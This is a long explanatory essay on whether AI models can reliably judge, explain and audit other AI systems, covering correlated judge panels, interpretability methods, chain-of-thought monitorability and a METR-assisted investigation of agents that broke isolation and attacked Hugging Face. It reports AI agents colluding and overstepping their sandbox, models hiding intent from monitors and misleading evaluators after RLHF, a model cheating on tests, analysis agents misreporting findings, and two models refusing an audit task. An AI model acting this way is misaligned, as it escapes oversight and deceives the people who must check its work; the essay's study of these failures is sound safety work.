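Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth when its judges' errors have such correlations. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer for each of 1,000 items. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes.

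The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of those items may have had two defensible answers, in which case the models were wrong only in siding with a minority of the annotators. But the panel was still worth only about two independent votes on RewardBench, where each pair of answers has a fixed correct choice.

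Kohli also tested the usual ways of making judges differ. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Judges from the same maker were only a little more correlated than judges from different makers, and the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model.

A judge of a different design may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 mistakes that a specialised decision model had made with high confidence. The median verdict of three large language models repeated the wrong answer in 82 of them. Because the sample includes only confident mistakes, it doesn't show how often the models share errors overall. Some of the 82 could also be errors in the reference labels, and another vote among models could not settle which.

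### Judges that favour their own output

A model that reviews its own work may also be biased towards it. This bias is hard to measure because a good model may deserve the high marks it gives itself, and a model that cannot solve a problem may accept its own wrong solution because it cannot recognise the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as how much more likely a model is to favour an inferior answer when it wrote that answer than when a comparable model wrote an equally inferior one.

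In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had judges score selections instead of written text, which removed clues of writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, their preference for their own disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after the researchers controlled for quality and severity. Adding the labels "self" and "other" brought a bias back. Judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of selections labelled as another's, whoever had made them.

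Hiding the author's name may not be enough when the judge can recognise the work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges to guess which outputs were their own. On a set of programming tasks, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 (1 means no bias) for outputs that a judge correctly recognised as its own.

A company can avoid self-preference in the strict sense by never letting a model judge its own work, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that the judge may still belong to the same family as the model it judges.

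Some tools for measuring self-preference bias themselves rely on AI judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares how a judge treats answers of equal quality, and uses automated scores to establish that they are equal. The scoring cost about $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators. If the scoring models favor the same kinds of answers as the judge being tested, they may rate answers as equal when they are not.

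### A unanimous panel that was wrong

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, preprint, October 2026) shows that unanimity can be strong evidence on one set of questions and much weaker evidence on another. Rhodes studied how AI agents could check their actions against rules that somebody else wrote. A few lines of code can settle whether a firm has kept its logs for 24 months, but whether a disclosure is "adequate" is a matter of judgment. A system has to sort a rule's conditions, which Rhodes calls predicates, into these two kinds. If it uses code to settle a matter of judgment, it may certify compliance that nobody has assessed.

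Four models from three companies sorted 832 predicates under several versions of the instructions, producing about 22,000 labels. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with scores of 0.92 to 0.99 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. The scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

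The models made opposite errors on this regulatory text. Llama-3.1 wrongly assigned 37% of the judgment predicates to code, while GPT-4o assigned 74% of the code-checkable ones to a judge. Models with such different biases seldom make the same mistake, so requiring all four to agree was a strict test. All four labeled 33 of the 231 predicates checkable, and 97% of these labels were correct, but the 33 included only about a fifth of the predicates that code could have checked.

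All four models tended to judge that code could check the rules of a deployed credit agent. They unanimously called 41 of 73 predicates checkable and were wrong about seven. Their precision was 83%, compared with a base rate of 67% across all 73 predicates. One rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. The agent fills in the consent field itself, so the seemingly simple check of reading that field would only repeat the agent's claim.

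Rhodes then used another model as a reference judge. For each of 173 predicates from the AI Act, he compared the judge's verdicts with the results of an automatically written check, and accepted the predicate if they agreed. Checks that agreed with the judge more often at first generally did so on new cases too, with agreement on those cases rising from 30% in the lowest band of initial agreement to 77% in the highest. The share of predicates that were actually checkable did not rise steadily with initial agreement.

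The judge always gave the same verdict on 16 of the 43 accepted predicates. Of the other 27, 67% were checkable, compared with 62% of all predicates on which the judge's verdict varied. Rhodes concludes that agreement with such a judge certifies nothing, because the judge shares the panel's blind spots. With only 27 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 67% figure runs from 48% to 81%, so a modest benefit is possible, but the experiment gives no good evidence of one.

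The study's ground truth has the same problem the study describes. A language model decided which predicates in the regulatory text were checkable, so the 97% measures the panel's agreement with that model. If the panel and the model share a blind spot, a mistake they both make would count as a success. The 83% is based on grading methods recorded in the agent's rule-set, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

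Rhodes partly addresses this with 53 FINRA rules that one person labelled without seeing the models' labels. The models disagreed with each other about as much as before, a result that doesn't depend on ground truth. But judged against the human labels, they now all leaned towards caution, so the test did not reproduce the opposite errors that Rhodes uses to explain the 97%.

### Getting more from imperfect checkers

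Perfect independence is unrealistic, and two human reviewers rarely have it either. In the worked example, a second checker with the same blind spot still cuts the chance of a flaw from 4.8% to 2.7%. Ron and colleagues found a larger benefit when they combined their programs into every possible group of three and used each group's majority answer. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for the groups. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, because a majority vote can overrule one faulty program but not two that share a fault.

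A company could also use disagreement within a panel to decide which items to send to people. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the items on which it was unanimous and 63% of the rest. Unanimous mistakes would still get through, and *JuryProbe* (2026) tries to reduce these by identifying the approvals most at risk from shared errors and checking them against outside evidence.

Adding similar checkers has drawbacks as well as limits. For six of Kohli's nine judges, removing that judge alone made the majority vote more accurate. If every checker has to approve a system, false alarms accumulate. Three independent checkers that each reject 5% of sound systems will together reject 14% of them.

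A less accurate checker with different blind spots can be more useful than another good checker with the same ones. After the three passes in the worked example, the chance of a flaw is 2.5%. A fourth checker that misses half of all flaws, independently of the others, would lower that to about 1.2%, which no number of checkers of the original kind could do.

Training models on different data should make their errors less alike, but companies draw on overlapping sources. Kohli found that coming from different companies is a poor sign that models really differ, but leaves open whether specialist training or panels that include people would do better. Goel and colleagues found early signs that changing the architecture may not be enough.

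A company can measure how much two checkers' blind spots overlap by planting faults and counting those that both miss. If each checker misses 20 of 100 planted faults, both should miss about four of the same faults if their misses are independent, or about 11 if they share the blind spot in the worked example. The test becomes impractical for very reliable checkers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot establish the independence of programs that almost never fail. For instance, two independent checkers that each miss one fault in 1,000 would both miss one in a million, and nobody has millions of known faults to test them on.

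Using different methods is a more promising way to get independent checks than using different models. Running a program can expose a fault even if every reader misunderstood the code in the same way, provided someone knows what the output should be.

Rhodes's final method tests each predicate's check directly and ignores the models' opinions about the predicate. To pass, a check must use records that the agent cannot write, change its result when someone changes the relevant facts, and keep its result when only the wording changes. On the credit agent's rules, the method accepted 20 predicates, of which 17 were really checkable. That is 85%, barely above the panel's 83%, and the method accepted half as many predicates as the panel. It still relied partly on AI judgment, because a model extracted the facts from the records.

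The engineer can test her scoring code without consulting a model. She can write 20 answers herself, some correct and some that only look complete, decide what mark each should get, and check whether the code gives the same marks. Twenty answers are a small sample, and the code may mishandle a kind of bad answer that she didn't think of. But her oversights are unlikely to match those of three models that learned from similar data, so this test could reveal a fault that all three missed.

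## Whether an AI's explanation of an AI system is faithful

The engineer's 20 answers would show her only how the scoring code marks those 20. To predict its marks for answers she hasn't thought of, she needs to know how the code works, and since she can't follow it, she might ask a model to explain it. Suppose the explanation is that the code gives full marks when the final answer is correct, when in fact it gives full marks to anything whose last line begins with "Answer:". She tests the explanation on 500 old answers. It predicts every mark, because all the correct answers happen to end with such a line and none of the incorrect ones do. It will fail on the first wrong answer that ends with such a line, and a model being trained to get high marks will probably produce many of those.

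A faithful explanation states what actually produced a system's behaviour. The engineer's explanation is unfaithful, but it is plausible: it sounds right because it describes what good scoring code would do. It is also useful for predicting marks on answers like the 500 old ones. A faithful explanation can be neither plausible nor useful. For example, a list of every multiplication inside a neural network would be faithful, but nobody could use it. A faithful explanation can also be incomplete. If the code also took marks off long answers, an explanation that mentioned only the last line would be true but would still mislead her.

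Checking more old answers of the same kind would not expose the mistake. She could expose it by changing only the cause the explanation names. The explanation implies that the mark will fall if she replaces the correct number in a final answer with a wrong one. When she does this and runs the code again, the mark stays the same, so she knows the explanation is false, even though she still doesn't know the real rule.

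### Explaining neurons with language models

Neural networks are harder to explain than ordinary code, because they consist of billions of numbers that come out of training, and no programmer decided what each one does. A neuron is a unit in a network that computes a number, its activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) that the network reads. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. Their method, known as automated interpretability, works like this:

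1. The researchers run GPT-2 on many passages and record how strongly a neuron activates on each token.
2. GPT-4, acting as the explainer, reads passages with the activations marked and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to, such as "years between 2000 and 2003".
3. GPT-4, acting as the simulator, reads the description and some passages without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
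4. A program compares the predictions with the recorded activations.

The score of a description *E* is

score(*E*) = correlation between *a*(*t*) and *â*(*t*, *E*) over the tokens *t* of the test passages

where *a* is the real activation and *â* is the simulator's prediction. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0.

The circularity arises at steps 2 and 3, because models both write the descriptions and interpret them. One of GPT-4's descriptions was "mentions of pizza and related food items". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) asks whether this covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If the explainer and the simulator both interpret such a phrase in the same odd way, the description will score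 well, but a person who reads it in the ordinary way will expect activations that never occur.

The recorded activations partly remove the circularity because they come from running GPT-2, so GPT-4 cannot raise a description's score just by rating it highly. Unlike Roxanne's fuel gauge, which could never fail her test, these descriptions could fail, and most scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement under the same title reported that, of 307,200 neurons, more than 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. It also cautioned that even high-scoring descriptions might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

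Huang and colleagues found that high-scoring descriptions did poorly on ordinary text too. They took 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 and tested each on two sets of sentences. The first set contained words that the description covered, and the neurons activated on 64% of these. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The second set contained words that activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered only half of them. Among these 300, descriptions with higher scores were no more accurate than those with lower scores.

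A description can be half false and still get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random, and only a random passage containing "2001" could expose the error. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that none of the five random passages does is 0.9999⁵, so the error would go undetected about 99.95% of the time.

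A neuron may also carry information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers can run GPT-2 on "The year after 2023 is" but give the neuron the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron supplies the year, the model should now write 2001. Huang and colleagues made such swaps in tasks on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, using groups of neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions. On most tasks, these swaps had about as much effect as swapping random neurons. The neurons themselves may be part of the problem, since the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron altered GPT-2's behaviour as predicted.

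### A control with random networks

Many researchers have since moved from neurons to features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. Automated interpretability works much the same way on features as on neurons.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on networks that had learned nothing. The researchers replaced the weights of trained language models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models, and had a Llama model describe the features. The same Llama model then used each description to distinguish passages with the right words marked from passages with the wrong words marked. In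 the larger networks, random and trained versions often scored similarly. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word.

The descriptions of the random networks may be true. Even a random network reacts differently to different words, and most of its features seemed to respond to only one word or a handful. "Activates on the word *river*" could be a faithful description of such a feature. But a high average score is not evidence that researchers have found concepts the network learned, because a network that learned no concepts gets a similar score. Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained networks but not in random ones, a difference the usual scores miss.

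### Reading activations in plain language

Newer methods let people ask questions directly about a model's internal state. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. It usually starts as a copy of that model.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested oracles on models with planted secrets. In the Taboo test, 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The oracle received activations from conversations in which the word never appeared, and named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, on models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time and the best earlier method 52%.

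Those earlier results came from auditing agents with ten tools, five that looked inside the model and five that only varied its prompts. The oracle needed only a single question and did better than every method that looked inside. On one of the three tests, though, it did worse than a prompting method that had the model complete a phrase such as "The secret is".

Because the researchers knew the secrets, they could check the oracle's answers without trusting any model. The oracle got about four in five Taboo words wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training, but the new oracles still often invented details. In one version of Taboo, Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% for single answers to 94.3%, but left only 19.4%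 of the questions answered. Repeating a question would still not expose an error that the oracle makes every time.

An oracle can also miss things. On a test for flattery, one oracle answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. How strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no" still separated cases with flattery from cases without it fairly well, so it had picked up information that its answers didn't convey. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that can fail to report particular concepts even when they are present in the activations. An oracle's "no" is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't hiding anything.

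### Whose knowledge the reader reports

A reader given a model's activations may answer a question correctly without using them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined an established test in which a reader receives a model's activations for a phrase about, say, the United States, and has to name the country's currency. The same question was also given to a model that saw the original text but no activations. Llama 3 got 64% right this way, the same as the better of two activation-reading methods. Another model, Ministral, got 68% right without activations and 61% with them.

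A model that reads another model's activations can answer questions about them from its own knowledge if the activations contain enough information to reconstruct the text. For example, it can infer that the text was about the United States and then answer from its own knowledge of currencies. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues reconstructed the text from the activations and asked a model about the reconstruction. This worked about as well as the better activation-reading method on most tasks. They also built a test in which the reader had knowledge that the subject model lacked, and the reader often reported that knowledge as if it were the subject's. Using a copy of the subject model as the reader would hide this fault, since both have the same knowledge.

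This objection mostly doesn't apply to Taboo, because the secret word is not in the text. Bauer and colleagues tried to write other questions with the same property. They had a model split a piece of reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the first half's text but might be answerable from its activations. These questions are harder to answer by reconstruction, but a model still has to judge which ones qualify.

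Some methods check a description by turning it back into activations. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes Oracle Lens, in which one model puts an activation into words and the rest of the system can reconstruct the activation from them. A close reconstruction shows that the words carry much of the original information. But as with GPT-4's neuron descriptions, the real activations only constrain the two models together. The models could in principle settle on a private code, so a person might take the words to mean something different from what they encode.

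### Models trained to explain themselves

A model might explain itself better than an outside reader can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer had to predict whether the hint would change the answer of the subject model, Qwen3-8B, and what that model would answer. The researchers could check each prediction by running Qwen3-8B with and without the hint, so they didn't need another model's opinion.

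A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on such examples was completely right in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model with the same training and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without it. The untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen questions on which about half the answers changed. The trained copy also predicted the effects of swapping internal activations more accurately than the Llama model (64.0% versus 54.1%).

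These results are good evidence that a model can learn to predict its own behaviour, at least on questions like those in its training. They don't show that Qwen3-8B would volunteer the reason for an answer, or that a copy trained on hints could identify influences that nobody trained it to look for. Li, Guo and colleagues say that people must still check self-explanations against other methods when the stakes are high.

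Circularity also affects another part of the same study, in which the explainers learned to describe features. The descriptions treated as correct came from automated interpretability, and a language model judged how closely each new description matched them. The judge agreed with people 81% of the time. When a simulator scored both sets, the self-explaining model's descriptions did slightly better than the ones it had learned from. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this to errors in the training descriptions. That is plausible, but confirming it without relying on another simulator would require comparing both sets directly with how the features behave.

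### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Many models write out a chain of thought before answering. Readers may take it for an explanation of the answer, but the model may have reached its answer another way. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they reordered the options in a set of example questions so that the correct choice was always (A). Models then became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and justified the choice with reasons that did not mention the pattern.

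Anthropic researchers tested later models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still useful because comparing the answers with and without the hint shows whether the hint mattered, and anyone can then read the reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

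On September 3, 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect what a model is doing, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performed a task, and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. OpenAI then compared the second model's answers with known results.

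Most of the decline came from Astra's reasoning being shorter and more often empty. The gap with Sol narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, but it remained in some tests. In one set of health questions, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them, much as in Turpin's experiments. Astra's reasoning was less open about the influence than Sol's on these questions, but its final answers acknowledged it more often.

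OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor in these tests and also as the model it compared with Astra. Sol may be better at interpreting reasoning like its own, which would exaggerate Astra's decline. OpenAI also traced some of the differences to the monitor's mistakes. The finding that Astra's reasoning is shorter doesn't depend on the monitor, because a program can count the words.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about their form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When told to think about anything except the question, it described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug and then gave the correct answer, which the text about the desk did not produce. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so harder tasks should still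 leave traces in what it writes. But Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

OpenAI points out that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade them, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The loss of information in ordinary use occurred without such instructions. Some outside experts are more worried about where Astra's design could lead. Fortune (2026) reported their fear that other companies would take its looped Transformer further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. A looped Transformer passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI says it is quite confident that this design does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

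### Which tests need a trusted model

Testing an explanation on new inputs requires no trusted model if a person can work out what the explanation predicts. People can do that for one neuron but not for 307,200, which is why Bills and colleagues used a simulator. If the explanation were a short program, no simulator would be needed, because a computer could run the program and compare its output with the real activations. Huang and colleagues favour formal languages of this kind over English because English is vague, and some researchers hope to base proofs about networks on such descriptions. The test inputs can also come from a model. Huang's team had GPT-3.5 write test phrases and judge which words a description covered, but people checked the results and found more than 95% of the sentences valid.

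Testing an explanation by intervention depends least on other models. Once someone has turned the explanation into a specific change to the system, a program can check whether the altered system outputs 2001 or 2024. The result is harder to interpret when the output is a long research plan, because deciding whether the plan has changed as predicted may again take an AI judge. A failed intervention does not always refute the explanation, since another part of the network may do the same job. A successful one shows that the named cause matters, but not that it is the only cause.

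Checking whether an explanation has recovered a planted fact requires no trusted model when the answer is a single word. Vaguer answers are harder to grade. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to give risky financial advice, then graded descriptions of what the training had changed on a five-point scale. A person or a model had to judge how close each description came. Planted facts also provide the best evidence about completeness, because researchers know what the explanation should have mentioned. With a model that has no planted facts, they can test each cause an explanation names, but they have no list of the causes it left out.

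## When the humans can only read the AI's report

Testing an explanation means running the system on new inputs or changing one of its parts. Often the person who has to decide whether to believe the explanation can do neither. The engineer has a half-page report that her scoring code is sound. Suppose she asks a model from another company and gets an equally fluent report that the code rewards answers for merely looking complete. She cannot follow the code, so she needs another way to decide which report to believe.

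### Choosing between experts

Alvin Goldman examined this problem for human experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He considered a layperson who hears two experts disagree about a subject she cannot judge, and listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments by qualified people, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

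Laypeople usually can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true. Goldman thought they could still learn something from how two experts argue, for instance if one answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring them. This is poor evidence about AI models, because a language model can quickly produce a fluent reply to any objection, whether or not the reply is sound. An argument helps the engineer much more if it directs her to something she can check, such as an input that the code will mark wrongly.

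Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim only if they might have disagreed had it been false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. AI models don't all defer to one source, but they share enough errors that the votes of nine models may provide only as much evidence as two independent votes.

A medical licence shows that people who understand medicine have examined the doctor. The nearest equivalents for a model are benchmark scores and audit reports, but other models often did the grading. There is also no agreed test of whether a model is fit to do safety research.

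Interests are easier to investigate in people than in models. The engineer can find out that a company profits when its model gets a good review, but it is harder for her to find out what the model's training has disposed it to do. A scheming model would also hide its objective.

Of the ways laypeople can judge human experts, checking their track records works best for AI. Goldman pointed out that a layperson who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. AI models are easier to test this way than human experts, because a company can run one on thousands of cases in an afternoon. But somebody has to recognise the right answers, and each new version of a model may behave differently from the one that earned the record.

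### Why approval favours hidden errors

Training can also make a model's reports harder to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process rewards answers that people approve of, including answers with errors they don't notice.

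Suppose a model writes 100 reports. Sixty are sound, 30 contain a fault that the reader notices, and 10 contain a fault that she misses. She approves 70 reports, of which 10, or 14%, are faulty. Training then replaces the 30 reports she rejects with ones she approves. If the replacements have the same six-to-one ratio of sound reports to faulty ones, she approves all 100 and 14% are still faulty. But on a hard task, it may be easier to make a fault less visible than to avoid it. If half the replacements contain a fault she misses, 25 of the 100 approved reports are faulty. The model has improved, with 75 sound reports instead of 60, but her approval no longer helps distinguish sound reports from faulty ones because she approves them all.

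An AI's report can mislead without anyone intending it to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes one way this can happen. If people prefer answers that accept their premises, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and training then strengthens agreement even with false premises. An engineer who asks such a model to confirm that her code is sound is likely to get that confirmation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while unverified claims, empty rhetoric and other misleading language became more common on one benchmark.

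*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leads models to mislead people. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers then checked the judgments of answers against answers that people had chosen without time limits, and the judgments of programs against a much larger set of tests.

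After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the model's work, although it was barely more accurate. In one version of the story task, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 47% of the earlier wrong answers and 70% of the later ones. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31% to 46%.

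In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones. The programs were also harder to read.

A later attempt to replicate part of the study failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the information it needed. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story text, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. With both faults fixed and a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it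 had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human part of the study. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. According to them, the original researchers defended the missing stories as a realistic model of evaluators who cannot check long documents. That defence is weak for ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to supply the relevant text, but the engineer is in the same position as a judge without the story. The 2024 experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often RLHF misleads people, but a fair illustration of what a model can learn when its judge has no means of checking its answers.

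Weak AI judges are vulnerable to the same problem. An article in The Decoder, an online publication about AI, describes an experiment by Ryd and colleagues on a model trained to give plausible wrong answers deliberately. They tried to restore its real ability with reinforcement learning, using a weaker model as the judge. On olympiad mathematics, nearly every run left the model no more accurate, because it learned to write wrong answers that convinced the judge. Training it to imitate the weaker model's answers before applying reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of its performance. A small amount of ground truth was also effective, since imitating just ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99%.

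OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising models when a monitor found "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the models to hide their intent.

### What persuasion experiments add

A model can also be persuasive without any fault in its training. In experiments on political questions, AI systems have matched or exceeded human persuaders at changing people's minds.

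These results further weaken Goldman's first kind of evidence. If a model can persuade people at least as well as a human can, its success in an argument is little evidence that it is right. But the experiments used political questions, where people's answers depend partly on their values and a change of mind need not be a mistake. They don't show how often a model could convince a specialist of a false technical claim. A reader of a technical report can also ask for a test result or the line of code in question. When she can't use either, she is closer to the position of a voter listening to a campaigner, except that she may not realise the report could have been written to persuade her.

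### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why.

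METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the material as 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. Even if the average transcript were only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read all 1,300.

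The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, again more than three people could examine closely. The investigators read many messages and some parts of transcripts themselves, but the analysis agents had usually chosen which parts.

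Sol would not do well on Goldman's list. It was a product of the company under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The rest ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. Sol's record was also poor. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that in METR's coding tests Sol had broken rules or exploited loopholes more than any other public model METR had evaluated.

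One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators said they expected that the agents had made other errors nobody had caught.

They also found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to check, and it misled them further by suggesting that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the other agents on the message board had approved it.

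Finally, METR noticed no lies from Sol, but was not confident that it would have detected any.

Some conclusions are firmer because the investigators checked them against something other than an analysis agent's opinion. The transcripts gave no exact times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. To check the estimates, they asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The clock readings were accurate to within seconds and the estimates between them to within a few minutes, though some estimates elsewhere may be off by hours.

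The investigators also tested whether they had most of the relevant transcripts. On their second visit, they picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to the transcripts they had been given. OpenAI got a similar result on a larger sample and then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. When the investigators repeated the test with 100 messages, an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 and a likely or definite author for six more. If 5% of the messages had come from agents outside the dataset, the chance of tracing at least 99 of the 100 would be under 4%.

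This check was good because it could have failed, and it did fail the first time. An analysis agent did the searching, but it had to name a specific place in a transcript where a person could look.

The findings about motives are weaker. An analysis agent classified why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour, and reported that 97 did so to get information about how the test was scored. The investigators did not have time to inspect these classifications carefully. Quotations in the report show that some agents reasoned this way, but not how many.

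Findings that something was rare are the weakest. Searches of the transcripts turned up few signs that agents meant to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. But an analyst that sees events from the agents' point of view tends to miss such signs, and one early search for deception missed examples that later analysis found. Another search, for agents that considered alerting a human, returned ten cases, and the investigators judged that only three to six were real. People can remove false cases by reading the ten, but to find any the search missed, they would have to read far more text than they can.

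METR thought that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but said that nobody could have done a comparable investigation in six days without AI. A person who reads even a small, well-chosen part of the material can make a large difference. When Anthropic tested its own audit procedure on three models built to commit sabotage, the automated auditor exposed only one on its own. A person found the evidence needed to catch the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

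### Auditors tested against human labels

METR's investigators had no answer key, so they could not measure how reliable their analysis agents were. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used transcripts that came with an answer key. METR had earlier collected transcripts of AI agents doing coding and research tasks, and its reviewers had labelled some of them for misconduct. Hall and Thompson gave these labelled transcripts to five AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused the task.

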